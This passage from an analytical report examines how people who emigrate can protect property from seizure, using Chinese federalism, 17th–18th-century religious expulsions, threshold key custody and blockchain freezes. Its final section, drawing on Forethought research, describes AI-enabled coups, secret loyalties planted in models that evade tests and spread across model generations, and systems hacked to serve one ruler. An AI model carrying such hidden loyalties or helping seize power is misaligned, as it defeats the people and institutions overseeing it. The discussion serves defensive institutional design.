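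They also argue that the centre could not easily take back the powers it had given away. After the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, Premier Li Peng tried to recover control of investment and finance from the provinces. The governor of Guangdong refused, many other governors sided with him, and Li backed down. The centre had made provinces hand over more revenue before, as recently as 1981.

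Weingast and his colleagues think reversal had become too expensive. The centre would have had to support millions of unemployed workers, and it no longer had the staff to plan the economy. Provinces had also hidden wealth from it by "storing wealth in people and in enterprises". This tactic could help people who leave, since the centre can't seize wealth it can't find. But local officials could still see the wealth and could take it themselves.

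Guangdong's refusal looks like a trigger strategy, but in 1994, the same year as the working paper, a tax reform still raised the centre's share of government revenue from about 22 percent to about 56 percent. The centre first had to make concessions, including a guarantee linked to what each province had collected in 1993, and it returned much of the money as transfers. The provinces could bargain over the terms but could not prevent the reform. Market reform and rapid growth continued, which suggests that the centre can take back fiscal power without destroying markets, and that markets may have depended less on the provinces' fiscal power than the theory implies.

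### Who disciplined the local officials?

Blanchard and Shleifer (2000), in *Federalism with and without Political Centralization*, give a different explanation of China's success. They compare China with Russia, which also gave its regions considerable power in the 1990s but whose local governments mostly obstructed new firms. In their model, a local government supports growth if

p × a × y > b,

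where *y* is the additional revenue from growth and *a* is the share the local government keeps. Its benefit from blocking growth, for instance through bribes from old firms, is *b*. The remaining term, *p*, is the officials' chance of keeping their posts if they support growth, divided by their chance if they block it.

In an example made up for this report, *y* is 10 and *b* is 3. If officials keep a tenth of the revenue and their choice does not affect their careers, the left side is 1, and they will block growth. If their share rises to 0.8, the left side rises to 8, and they will support growth. They would also support growth with a share of only a tenth if supporting it made them four times as likely to keep their posts.

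China had both advantages. According to the study that Blanchard and Shleifer cite, its provinces kept about 80 percent of additional revenue while Russian cities kept 10 percent, though cities and provinces are not quite comparable. The Communist Party could also promote or dismiss governors, whereas Russian governors by then had to win elections over which Moscow had little influence. Blanchard and Shleifer think the power to dismiss mattered more, and conclude that federalism needs political centralisation to work.

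If they are right, China's example gives people who leave little reason to expect protection. The Party's hold over governors stopped local officials from protecting old firms, but a governor whom the central government can dismiss is unlikely to defend an emigrant whose property it wants to seize. The model also assumes that the central government wants growth. If it wanted to punish people for leaving, it could use the same power to make governors help.

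Central governments can also control provinces through money. Weingast describes regimes that pay for water, roads and schools only in places that vote for them. A province that needs those payments would risk losing them if it protected the property of people the central government regards as enemies.

Other scholars doubt that decentralisation explains China's growth at all. *Did Government Decentralization Cause China's Economic Miracle?* (2011) reviews the main arguments for a link, including the claim that decentralisation restrained a predatory central government, and finds none convincing. In *Does Federalism Preserve Markets?* (1997), Jonathan Rodden and Susan Rose-Ackerman criticise the theory for paying too little attention to what local politicians want. A politician may gain more from protecting an established local business than from attracting a new one. Competition also favours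 owners whose capital can move, so owners of land or old factories may have to pay a larger share of the taxes.

Even when regions compete successfully for capital, they can harm people who need the national courts. *State corroding federalism* argues that regions may attract capital by shielding firms from national tax collectors, regulators and bankruptcy courts, and gives examples from Russia, China and the United States. An emigrant who has lent money to such a firm would lose out, because the region wants the firm to stay and no longer needs the lender.

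### Police from another province

Since about 2023, Chinese lawyers, business owners and journalists have complained of "distant-water fishing", in which police from one province travel to another, detain the owner of a private company and freeze its accounts, sometimes over what looks like an ordinary commercial dispute. Fines and confiscated assets can end up in the budget of the local government that sent the police. Some of these cases no doubt involve real crimes, especially online fraud with victims in many provinces, and outsiders can rarely tell how many do not.

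These companies are much like leavers to the province that sends the police, because they pay it no taxes and employ none of its residents. In the example of the twenty firms, the province would gain 100 by robbing such a company and lose nothing, since its own firms would have no reason to move. The company's home province would bear the loss. Competition between provinces can't prevent this kind of seizure, because the victim has no business there to withdraw.

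Hard budget constraints may even increase the risk to outsiders. Weingast expects them to encourage careful spending, but he also assumes that all officials favour policies that bring in revenue. A province that can't expect a bailout and whose income from land sales has collapsed has more reason to look for money elsewhere, and if it has to leave its own taxpayers alone, outsiders are the obvious people to take it from.

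The remedy has to come from a government above both provinces. China's Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since 20 May 2025, requires officials who act outside their own region to respect the legal limits on their powers and follow set procedures. If two authorities can't agree on which has jurisdiction, their common superior decides. The law also forbids using criminal or administrative powers to interfere illegally in economic disputes. These rules are meant to provide part of Weingast's third condition, a common market policed by the centre. The Wire China's *China Must Rein in Local Governments* (2024) had argued that decentralisation was essential to the early boom but that further reform would require the centre to reassert control.

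A stronger central government may well protect a company in Guangdong from police in another province. It would be poor protection for someone whose property it wanted to seize itself, and an emigrant has to consider both dangers.

### The right to leave with one's property, 1555 and 1648

The Holy Roman Empire is an older test case, and it had rules specifically for people who left. It consisted of several hundred territories, most of them in what is now Germany, under an elected emperor. It divided authority among rulers who were subject to a common law, but it was not a market-preserving federation, since its princes charged tolls on one another's trade.

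The Peace of Augsburg (1555) allowed each prince to choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave with their families, but they first had to pay the customary departure tax, and serfs had to buy their freedom. Calvinists and other non-Lutheran Protestants had no such right. For those it covered, the treaty replaced unlimited expropriation with a tax, though princes could still dispute how high a reasonable tax was.

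The Peace of Westphalia (1648), which ended the Thirty Years' War, went further. It recognised Calvinism and protected religious practice that had existed in a territory in 1624. Dissenters without that protection might still have to leave, but they could either sell their property or keep it and have someone else manage it. They could return to inspect it, pursue lawsuits or collect debts. The treaty gave people who changed their religion after it was made at least three years to leave, and forbade excessive taxes on what emigrants took with them.

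These terms address all three breaches described at the start. Seizure was illegal, and the right to appoint a manager and collect debts made it harder to cut an owner off from his wealth by keeping him out. The three years meant sellers did not have to accept the first offer. But when a ruler did not want to comply, the treaty relied on other princes to enforce it.

### The Salzburg Protestants

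On 31 October 1731 Leopold Anton von Firmian, the Catholic prince-archbishop of Salzburg, signed an order expelling the Protestants from his territory. Labourers and servants without land had eight days to leave, while property owners had one to three months, depending on their wealth. Firmian justified the short deadlines by arguing that the Protestants were rebels and so could not claim the three years the treaty allowed. He did not have to repeal the rule if he could argue that it did not apply, just as the EU governments avoided the need for unanimity by choosing another legal basis.

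The Protestant princes objected through their joint body at the Imperial Diet, the assembly of the Empire's rulers. Emperor Charles VI was Catholic, but he had a reason to urge restraint because he wanted the princes to support his daughter's right to inherit his lands. Firmian extended the deadline for landowners until the spring of 1732. About 20,000 people left in all.

Most of the Salzburg emigrants went to Prussia. King Frederick William I invited them in February 1732. He needed settlers because plague had emptied much of East Prussia about twenty years earlier. He treated the emigrants as his own subjects and threatened to retaliate against Catholics in his lands if Salzburg mistreated them. Prussian officials then arranged the sale of the emigrants' farms in Salzburg and collected debts owed to them, recovering part of what they had left behind. They probably didn't recover the full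 value, because thousands of people had to sell at about the same time and buyers knew it.

Here, competition for people helped the emigrants after they had left. Prussia gained taxpayers, who could use any money it recovered for them to start new farms. It could also punish the archbishop for the seizure by harming people he cared about. This method was ugly, because the Catholics who would have suffered had done nothing to the Salzburgers. The case also shows that people who leave can gain a protector by joining another power, which a community that wants to live under no ruler can't easily do.

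### The Huguenots

French Protestants, known as Huguenots, had a much stronger ruler and no comparable treaty. In October 1685 Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had allowed them to practise their religion since 1598. Ministers who refused to convert had two weeks to leave. Other Protestants had to stay, and the king forbade them to take their property abroad. Men who tried to escape risked being sent to row in the galleys, and women risked imprisonment and the loss of their goods.

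Perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 fled anyway over the following years. Those already abroad could reclaim their property if they returned within four months, but otherwise the Crown would confiscate it. An edict of December 1689 gave much of the fugitives' property to their nearest relatives in France, who were expected to live as Catholics. The people most likely to defend the absent owners therefore now held some of their property. Some families may have secretly sent money abroad, which was illegal.

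Foreign rulers competed for the Huguenots as eagerly as Prussia later did for the Salzburgers. Within weeks of the revocation of the Edict of Nantes, the Elector of Brandenburg offered them land, tax relief and building materials, and about 20,000 accepted. England and the Dutch Republic took in many more. But none of these governments could make Louis XIV return the refugees' houses. In December 1790, decades after the original owners had died, the revolutionary National Assembly ordered the state to return to their descendants any confiscated property it still held.

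The same family of rulers took in both groups but recovered property only for the Salzburgers. The treaty may explain the difference, since it gave Prussia a legal claim and allies at the Diet. Relative strength may explain it just as well, because Brandenburg could not frighten France the way Prussia could frighten an archbishop.

The two rulers' aims also differed. Firmian wanted the Protestants gone, so he had little reason to make leaving expensive, while Louis wanted to keep his, and confiscation was a way to raise the cost of leaving. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, but they do show that rulers competing for new subjects may welcome emigrants generously without being able to recover the property they left behind.

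## What happens when several custodians hold the keys?

Louis XIV could confiscate the Huguenots' houses because nobody can carry a house across a border. Savings are easier to protect, since an owner can divide control over them before leaving. Suppose a family about to emigrate entrusts its savings to five custodians. A custodian is a person, institution or AI system that holds assets, or the keys to them, for someone else. Under a threshold rule, at least *k* of the *n* custodians must approve any transfer. With a three-of-five rule, one corrupt custodian can't steal the money, and the family can still recover it if one custodian dies or loses a key.

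A dominant power that wants the money has to capture several custodians rather than one, by bribery, threat, replacement or hacking. How much harder this is depends on the threshold, and even more on whether a single event could give the power control of them all.

### Splitting a key

The key to a digital asset is a very large secret number. Anyone who knows it can sign an order to move the asset, and the computers that keep the ownership records will accept the signature. The custodians therefore need a way to divide this number so that any three of them can recover it but two can learn nothing about it.

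The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979, known as secret sharing. To divide the secret number 7 among five custodians, hide it in a curve such as

f(x) = 7 + 2x + x².

The secret is the curve's value at *x* = 0. The custodians receive its values at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Only one curve of this type passes through any three of these points, so three custodians can work out the curve and find its value at zero. Those with the first three shares would calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two custodians cannot find the secret, because for every possible secret there is a curve of this type that passes through both their points. Real systems choose the other coefficients at random and use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the size of a share reveals nothing either.

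Putting the key back together is risky because whoever owns the computer the custodians use can copy the key and later move the asset alone. Threshold signing avoids this by letting the custodians produce a joint signature from their shares without rebuilding the key.

In a multi-signature arrangement, each custodian has a separate key, and the record-keeping software moves the asset only if it receives at least *k* valid signatures. This is simpler, and the software can apply different thresholds to different kinds of payment. But anyone who can change the software can also change the rule and bypass the custodians' keys. Land and bank deposits have the same weakness, since a registrar or a bank can act without anybody's key.

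### Three of five

The dominant power must capture *k* custodians to seize the assets, and *n* − *k* + 1 to block a release to the owner, because that leaves only *k* − 1, one short of the threshold. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so if the threshold rises by one, the power must capture one more custodian to seize the assets and one fewer to block their release.

Suppose the power captures each of five custodians with probability 0.1, and capturing one makes it no easier to capture another.

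| Approvals needed | Captures needed to seize | Chance of seizure | Captures needed to block a release | Chance of a blocked release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 0.41 | 5 | 0.00001 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 0.081 | 4 | 0.00046 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.00856 | 3 | 0.00856 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 0.00046 | 2 | 0.081 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.41 |

A single custodian would leave the owner with a 10 percent chance of seizure and a 10 percent chance of never getting the money. A three-of-five rule cuts each risk to less than a tenth of that. Requiring unanimity makes seizure almost impossible, but the owner then has a 41 percent chance of never getting the money. As with vetoes, a high threshold protects the default outcome, which here is that the money stays where it is.

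The 0.1 chance of capture has to cover the whole time the custodians hold the assets. If it were a yearly risk and captured custodians stayed captured, each would have a 41 percent chance of being under the power's control after five years. The chance of seizure under a three-of-five rule would then be about one in three. Someone who leaves at forty and wants a pension at seventy would have to check and replace custodians regularly, or pay someone trustworthy to do it.

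Adding custodians also helps only if most of them are reliable. If the power had a 0.6 chance of capturing each custodian, it would have a 0.68 chance of capturing at least three of five, so the owner would be better off with one custodian than with five.

### One flaw that captures everyone

All these figures are valid only if the custodians fail independently of each other, which is hard to achieve. The five custodians may keep their keys on the same brand of device or use the same software. They may all be banks that need a licence from the same central bank, in which case one order could capture all of them. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or flaw makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail together.

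Add a 5 percent chance of a flaw that gives the power all five custodians. The chance of seizure under a three-of-five rule becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00856 ≈ 0.058,

almost seven times what it was. The table compares ways of reducing it.

| Rule | Chance of a shared flaw | Chance of seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5% | 0.058 |
| 5 of 5 | 5% | 0.050 |
| 5 of 9 | 5% | 0.051 |
| 3 of 5 | 1% | 0.018 |

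Adding four more custodians lowers the risk by less than one percentage point, and even a hundred more could not bring it below 5 percent. Making the shared flaw less likely helps far more. An emigrant who already has five custodians in one country should therefore move two or three of them abroad before hiring a sixth at home. AI custodians have the same problem if they all run on the same model.

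Even with a 0.058 chance of success, trying to seize assets worth 100 would bring the dominant power only 5.8 on average. That is well below the 50 that honouring the promise was worth in the earlier example, but it is enough to tempt a power that would lose no trade with the leavers.

### Easier to return than to take

The owner can set different thresholds for different payments. Suppose any two of the five custodians can return the assets to their owner, but any other transfer needs four. The power must then capture four custodians to send the assets elsewhere. It must also capture four to block a return, because any two honest custodians can make one. The risks of seizure and of a blocked return each fall to 0.00046, about a nineteenth of the risk when every transfer needs three of five. Requiring all five for other transfers would cut the risk of seizure to 0.00001 without making a return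 any harder.

These figures apply only if everyone knows who the owner is. If two captured custodians can name an accomplice as the owner and call the theft a return, seizure requires only two captures. Its probability then rises to 0.081, almost ten times the probability under the three-of-five rule.

One remedy is to let the low threshold apply only to an account that the owner names before leaving. This works until the owner loses access to that account or dies. Somebody must then approve a new account, and if that takes four custodians, the power can block an honest change by capturing two. An outside registrar could decide instead, but if the power captured the registrar, honest custodians would obey the false record and hand over the money. If the chance of that capture is 0.1, the owner faces the same risk as with a single custodian.

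Returning the money to the right person may not protect it either. The dominant power could arrest an emigrant's brother and demand that the emigrant ask for the savings and send them home. The custodians would see a valid request from the true owner. A community that has left may also split, and two councils may each ask for its treasury.

### Steem and Hive

Blockchains provide public evidence of what custodians do when they can agree to take property. A blockchain is a shared record of who owns what, kept by many computers running the same software. Normally an asset on it moves only if its holder's key signs the order. But the people who run the computers can adopt new software, which makes them joint custodians of everything on the record. Most miners on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, adopted such a change in 2016 after someone drained an investment fund called the DAO. Buterin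 (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that the change moved about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, into a recovery contract, and that roughly 85 percent of miners adopted it.

On Steem, a blockchain for social media, coin holders elect twenty block producers who maintain the record. Software changes need approval from 17 of them, so any four can block a change. *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a buyer replaced all twenty within an hour. If a hostile buyer had an independent 10% chance of capturing each producer, the chance of capturing at least 17 would be less than one in 100 trillion.

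Justin Sun, the founder of a rival network called TRON, bought Steemit Inc. early in 2020. The company was behind Steem's main application and held about a fifth of all Steem coins. It had promised not to vote with these coins, but nobody had agreed with Sun on what would happen to them after the sale. The producers therefore changed the software to stop five accounts from voting or transferring coins. On 2 March twenty newcomers replaced the producers and lifted the restrictions. The exchanges Huobi and Binance had voted for the newcomers with a very large number of coins. Both denied taking bribes and withdrew their votes, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020).

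The voting system made the takeover easier. A Steem holder can vote for up to thirty candidates, and each vote carries the full weight of the holder's coins. A group with 40 coins can therefore win all twenty seats against a group with 35. If each coin could support only one candidate, the smaller group could win about nine seats, and it would need only four to block a change. Steem had a high threshold, but holders elected all twenty producers in the same vote, so losing that vote was a common-cause failure.

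The old producers left and in March started Hive, a copy of Steem that kept its accounts and balances but excluded the coins Sun had bought. Unlike most people who leave, they could take a copy of their property, though the originals stayed on Steem.

On 20 May 2020 Steem's new producers adopted a software change that seized the coins of 64 accounts. According to CoinDesk's *Steem Hard Fork Confiscates $6.3M, Community Immediately Takes It Back* (2020), the accounts held 23.6 million coins, worth about $6.3 million. One owner, Dan Hensley, said he was losing about $1 million. Holders who had locked up coins to vote could withdraw them only in thirteen weekly instalments, so someone who began withdrawing on the day Hive started would have received at most eight by 20 May.

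The producers defended the seizure as protection for users' property in a post called *Steem Consensus Witness Statement*. They accused the account holders of "criminal activities", including attempts to destabilise the network, and of spamming users and spreading disinformation. They said Hive's founders had themselves violated property rights by withholding 83.2 million of the new coins from 326 Steem users, and that the old producers had frozen Steemit's accounts without notice.

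The complaint about Hive has some merit, since both groups took from their opponents as soon as they controlled the software. Hive's supporters could answer that no Hive coins existed before the split, so nobody could lose any. The producers replied that Hive's own records showed it transferring the coins out of the users' accounts. No court or neutral body had to rule on the dispute before the 64 owners lost their coins.

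Seizing the coins had required 17 approvals, but they went to a single account, community321, which anyone with its key could empty. Soon afterwards somebody reportedly moved them to the exchange Bittrex to return them to their owners, though Steem's producers seemed determined to recover the coins.

The seizure probably made some people who had lost nothing think less of Steem. One user replied to the announcement that "a blockchain that can and does seize funds is a worthless blockchain", which is close to Assadi's argument about the fear of being next. Others thought Hive's founders were getting what they deserved. The fear that more people would leave did not stop the producers. Sun denied any part in the seizure.

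Li and colleagues found that the takeover left voting power on Steem much more concentrated. Voting power on Hive was less concentrated than on Steem after the takeover, but more concentrated than on Steem before it. The people who moved to Hive therefore recovered only part of the independence they had lost.

### Sui and Cetus

In May 2025 hackers robbed Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators, who run the network much as Steem's block producers run theirs, quickly froze about $162 million of the stolen funds. Cetus then asked the validators to approve a software change that would move the money without the hackers' signatures.

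Sui Foundation's *Cetus incident response onchain community vote* sets out the rules. Validators voted in proportion to their stake, the coins that they and their supporters had committed to the network. The foundation left out its own stake to stay neutral. To pass, the proposal needed more than half the stake to vote yes or no, and more stake for yes than for no. Just over a quarter of the stake could therefore in principle have approved it, though validators would still have had to install the new software.

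Validators with 90.9 percent of the stake voted yes. The Defiant's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* reports that less than one percent opposed the change, and that the vote opened on 27 May and ended after two days, though the rules allowed a week. Cetus promised to repay its users in full from the recovered money, its own treasury and a loan from the foundation.

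The change let a chosen address act as each of the hackers' two addresses for only one specified transaction. Nobody could reuse it to steal from someone else, but the validators could still vote for a similar change aimed at a different account.

The money went into a multi-signature wallet that needed four of six keys. Cetus, the foundation and OtterSec, a security auditor, held two keys each. Cetus was to propose payments, and OtterSec was to check them against the published recovery plan. The foundation would sign only if one of the others could not.

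Three organisations held the six keys, and any two of them together had the four they needed. If a thief had a 0.1 chance of capturing each organisation, the chance of losing the money would be 0.028, compared with about 0.0013 if six independent holders had one key each. All three organisations also had close ties to Sui, so there may have been fewer than three independent custodians.

Most people would call the result just, since the validators took the money from thieves to compensate their victims. But it is a worrying precedent, because 90.9 percent were in favour, so even a nine-tenths requirement would not have protected the hackers. A threshold rule stops a taking only if enough custodians object, and leavers whom most people at home regard as traitors might have as few defenders as the hackers did.

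Custodians sometimes back down. In June 2022 users of Solend, a lending platform on the Solana blockchain, voted to take control of a very large borrower's account. The developers feared that an automatic sale of the borrower's collateral would swamp the market. After a public outcry over the plan's legality and the low turnout, a second vote reversed it (Fortune, *Solana DeFi platform Solend votes to reverse emergency powers*, 2022). By then Solana's price had recovered to about $35, well above the $22.30 that would have triggered the sale, so giving up the plan had become much less risky.

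### Two freezes on Arbitrum in 2026

In 2026 a much smaller group used the same kind of power twice. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, has a Security Council that can change its core software in an emergency. On 21 April the council moved 30,765 ether, worth about $71 million, out of the account of someone who had robbed a service called KelpDAO three days earlier. According to the council's announcement, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), it added a function to the software that let the council act as the account's owner, used that function to transfer the ether, and then removed it.

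Replying to the announcement, Robby Greenfield of tokedex.org approved of the rescue but pointed out that nine of the council's twelve members could use this power against any account. Other users asked what would stop the council from acting in a less clear case, and who could request that it act.

Releasing the money required a vote of Arbitrum's token holders, which takes about 49 days from first discussion to execution, according to Goverland's published timetable. This makes returning assets harder than taking them, because nine people can freeze an account immediately, while the owner has to wait for thousands of token holders to vote.

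In this case the dispute over who owned the money also ended up in court. The lawyer Charles Gerstein represents people who hold American court judgments against North Korea totalling about $877 million. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, a thread on Arbitrum's forum, gave notice on 30 April that nobody could transfer the ether without a court's permission. He argued that North Korean hackers had carried out the theft, and that the ether was therefore North Korean property his clients could claim.

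Aave, a lending service whose users had lost money, replied that a thief does not own what he steals. It also argued that nobody had proved North Korea's involvement (The Block, *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze*, 2026). If Aave is right, the depositors have owned the money all along. Neither an Arbitrum council nor a group of keyholders could settle who owns the money.

A first vote had already backed the release with 91 percent support. In May a federal judge in Manhattan let token holders vote on sending the ether to the company Aave LLC, but the restraint would still apply after the transfer, according to yyctrader in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*. Several delegates, who vote on behalf of token holders, supported the plan. The governance team of the research group L2BEAT denied that the court had forced the outcome, while another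 delegate wanted a standing policy on frozen assets, according to the forum thread *[Constitutional] AIP*.

The council acted again on 30 October, the day after hackers robbed Binance. It froze 8,426 ether and about 74.6 million ARB, the tokens that carry votes on Arbitrum. *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) put the total at about $30 million. The smallest quorum for releasing frozen assets is 150 million ARB, so the hackers had taken almost half the votes needed for one. As on Steem, someone who acquired enough coins could also gain influence over the custodians.

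On 5 November, Binance asked for the assets back. By early December, votes in favour had reached 160.6 million ARB, enough for a quorum, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). The council had frozen the assets within about a day of the theft, but on the 49-day timetable Binance could get them back around 24 December at the earliest, eight weeks after the freeze.

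Binance also promised to cover, without limit, any losses that the Arbitrum Foundation, the developer Offchain Labs or the council's members might suffer from the return. *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (蕃新聞, 2026) adds that the proposal would pause if a court order barred the transfer. A large exchange can afford such a promise and can get token holders interested in its case, but an emigrant whose savings a council had frozen by mistake could probably do neither.

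## Can enforcement be divided among independent AI systems?

Seizing property has always required people to do the work. Louis XIV needed officials to find the Huguenots' houses and guards to stop fugitives at the border, and Arbitrum's Security Council needs nine members to agree before it can act. Any of these people might refuse, demand a share or warn the owner. If AI systems did the work instead, a ruler would have far fewer people to persuade.

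Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in April 2025. The paper, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger for whole governments. It points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, but a leader with advanced AI might not. He could openly insist on AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build in a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, and a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to hack everyone else's. All this would require AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025.

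Taking property from leavers would be easier than a coup, because the ruler is already in office, the victims are few and most of the work is clerical. In the earlier example, the ruler gained more by keeping his promise than by attempting a seizure once officials were more likely than not to refuse. Suppose five offices must each process the order, and each office's clerk has an independent 0.2 chance of refusing. The probability that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. The attempt brings the ruler about 33 on average, less than the 50 he gets by keeping his promise.

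Suppose copies of one AI system run all five offices and respond alike. If there is a 0.2 chance that this system refuses such orders, the ruler's expected gain from the attempt is 80. Before giving the order, he can also try one justification after another on a private copy until it accepts, whereas a human clerk who heard the first attempt might tell others.

Cheap AI labour would also let governments use legal powers they now lack the staff to exercise. An absent owner's account holding 300 is safe if tracing it costs 500 in clerks' time, but not if software can trace it for 5. Forethought adds that a government living on taxes from AI companies may lose its economic reason to keep citizens prosperous, as some oil-rich governments have. Olson's stationary bandit would then have less reason to spare either residents or people who leave.

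### Four jobs to divide

Forethought advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no single provider can turn all of those systems against the state. The same principle could protect property. At least four jobs need dividing, and each gives whoever controls it a different way to harm someone who leaves.

| Job | What a captured system could do |
|---|---|
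| Holding assets | Send the savings to someone else |
| Judging claims | Decide that the leaver is not the owner, or keep asking for more documents |
| Carrying out orders | Freeze the account without a ruling, or ignore a ruling to pay |
| Training and updating the systems | Change how any of the others behave |

Suppose a woman has emigrated and asks for the 200,000 she left in savings. One company's AI system holds the money, another's checks her claim and a third's makes the payment. Moving the money requires all three systems. If the dominant power has an independent 0.1 chance of capturing each one, the chance that it captures all three and can seize the money is 0.001. But it can block her payment by capturing any one of them, and the chance of that is about 0.27.

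Now suppose one ministry controls the updates for all three systems. It changes the judging system so that a foreign address counts as evidence of fraud, and it programs the payment system to send the proceeds of fraud to the treasury. The custody system then releases the money because it has received a valid ruling. Each company can truthfully report that its system followed the procedure. If the power has a 0.1 chance of capturing the ministry, the risk of seizure rises to about 0.101, roughly a hundred times what it was.

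Control over updates therefore needs to be divided too. Forethought recommends that different human teams control different stages of development, even after AI can do all the technical work, and that several people review the code. Developers can also compute a digital fingerprint of a finished model and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. If anyone alters the model, its fingerprint will no longer match the stored copies.

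A matching fingerprint shows only that nobody has changed the model since its developers finished it. The model could already have had a hidden loyalty by then. Forethought describes how a chief executive could direct one generation of AI systems to build the same loyalty into the next, until a compromised system reached the army. Auditors would need the training data, the code and its history as well as the finished model. They might still miss the loyalty if their own AI were much weaker than the developer's.

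Buying from several companies fails in a similar way if they all designed their products with the same AI project's systems. Forethought therefore wants the underlying AI to come from different projects too. Systems from rival projects could also monitor one another if no project was far ahead.

Forethought suggests either splitting armed machines into small groups under different officers or requiring several people to approve orders to a large group, perhaps with a court able to veto those orders. It also raises, more tentatively, a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens. The ban would still allow their use abroad, so it would not protect a community that had left for another country.

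### Many copies of one system

An AI system that protects people who leave today may behave differently after years of new experience. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, proposes ways for an institution to prevent this. For an important decision, it could start fresh copies of the original system, explain the situation to each in a slightly different way and let them discuss it. It could also take a majority vote among many systems with slightly different backgrounds.

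Voting works well against random drift. If each of five copies has an independent 5 percent chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority has drifted is about 0.1 percent. An institution built this way might make the promise that Olson thought no autocrat could make. If the dominant power wrote protection for leavers into the copies' original values and gave up the ability to change them, its successors' intentions would no longer matter.

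But all the copies serve whatever values the institution started with. One example in *AGI and Lock-in* is a system that always does what a particular group of people would have wanted. If that group wants the leavers' land, the vote makes the seizure more reliable. *AGI and Lock-in* also says that an institution with unchallenged economic and military power could use surveillance to stop others from leaving its domain for uninhabited parts of space. Leavers might then be unable to protect their property or take it elsewhere.

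Tsebelis's idea of absorption explains why adding copies of the same AI system does not help. Even if every copy had a veto, five hundred would block only what one would, because they all have the same preferences. Extra protection would require a different system, one that favored letting leavers keep more of their property.

### Systems that answer to different people

Leavers could supply that different system themselves. Their own AI would have to approve any transfer of their property to someone else, while the state's AI and perhaps a foreign court's would check that claims were genuine. The leavers would then have a veto, exercised by a system designed to let them keep everything. This protects them only if the dominant power cannot take the property without their system's approval. Digital money can meet that condition if transfers require the system's signature, but a robot could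 still change the locks on a house without it.

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) designed a government for AI agents that belong to different owners. The agents propose and vote on rules for particular projects, and the winning proposals become smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. Ordinary software enforces the contracts, so people can read the rules even if they cannot follow an agent's reasoning. Humans settle disputes, and only humans can change the constitution. Every agent has a registered human owner, who loses money if the agent breaks the rules.

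A panel of at least five people can freeze operations, amend the constitution and order penalties. Each member puts up a deposit. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough members would cost 67 to 80 percent of the value at stake, and conclude that bribery would be irrational. But on those figures alone, someone who could take the full value would still have 20 to 33 percent of it left after paying the bribes. A dominant power could also threaten the members instead of paying them.

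The design gives each agent one vote, so leavers in a minority would depend on the human-written constitution's prohibitions for protection. It also depends on the trustworthiness of four built-in systems, which register members, run debates, supply evidence and turn decisions into code. Anyone who controlled updates to these systems would have much the same power as the ministry in the savings example. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the design has no defence if the human panel is corrupt and most agents are hostile.

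When the researchers published the AgentCity design in April 2026, they had run only a pilot with five agents and mock contracts. The main experiment, still in progress, would compare four arrangements, from no rules to the complete system, with 200 agents and ten runs of each. Halfway through, the researchers planned to add 15 hostile agents, five of them voting as a bloc, and remove 20 of the most reputable agents. They did not plan to test an owner who deliberately directs agents to break the rules, which is the attack leavers would fear most. AgentCity is therefore a detailed proposal, with no evidence yet that it would protect a minority.

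### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to take part in an illegal seizure, whoever gave the order. AI companies already publish documents describing how their systems should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and use them in training. Forethought recommends that such documents require systems to follow the law and refuse to help anyone get around security measures or insert secret loyalties.

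AI systems that refuse orders can constrain a ruler more than human officials can, because he can usually find some official who is willing to sign. If every available system refuses, he has to do the work by hand or build another system. But the systems may all accept the same bad argument. Forethought describes a hypothetical rushed military purchase in which developers train robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Such robots would carry out some illegal orders.

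The law may also be on the ruler's side. In 1832, an AI system that followed the law would have had to respect the Supreme Court's ruling in *Worcester v. Georgia*. But by 1838 there was also a treaty ceding the Cherokees' land, which the Senate had ratified by a single vote although most Cherokees rejected it. Whether the system helped to expel them would have depended on how it determined who could sign for the Cherokee nation.

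A system could instead follow a treaty that protected people who leave, since a legislature cannot rewrite a treaty on its own. But in Salzburg, such a system would have had to decide whether the Protestants had lost their rights under the Peace of Westphalia by rebelling, and the archbishop would have supplied much of the evidence.

A system that does nothing whenever the law is unclear can harm people who leave too, by holding on to their savings. Its instructions would need a default for unclear cases, such as releasing the money to the registered owner unless a court orders otherwise within sixty days.

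| Design | What it guards against | How leavers could still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one system vote | Random drift and isolated errors | The copies all serve values that exclude leavers |
| Systems answer to different people, including leavers | Any transfer that needs the leavers' approval | The power acts without approval, or the systems deadlock over a release |
| Systems refuse unlawful seizures | Illegal orders | The power changes the law, the evidence or the system |

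A government could combine all three. The combination would still be only as strong as the independence of its parts.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

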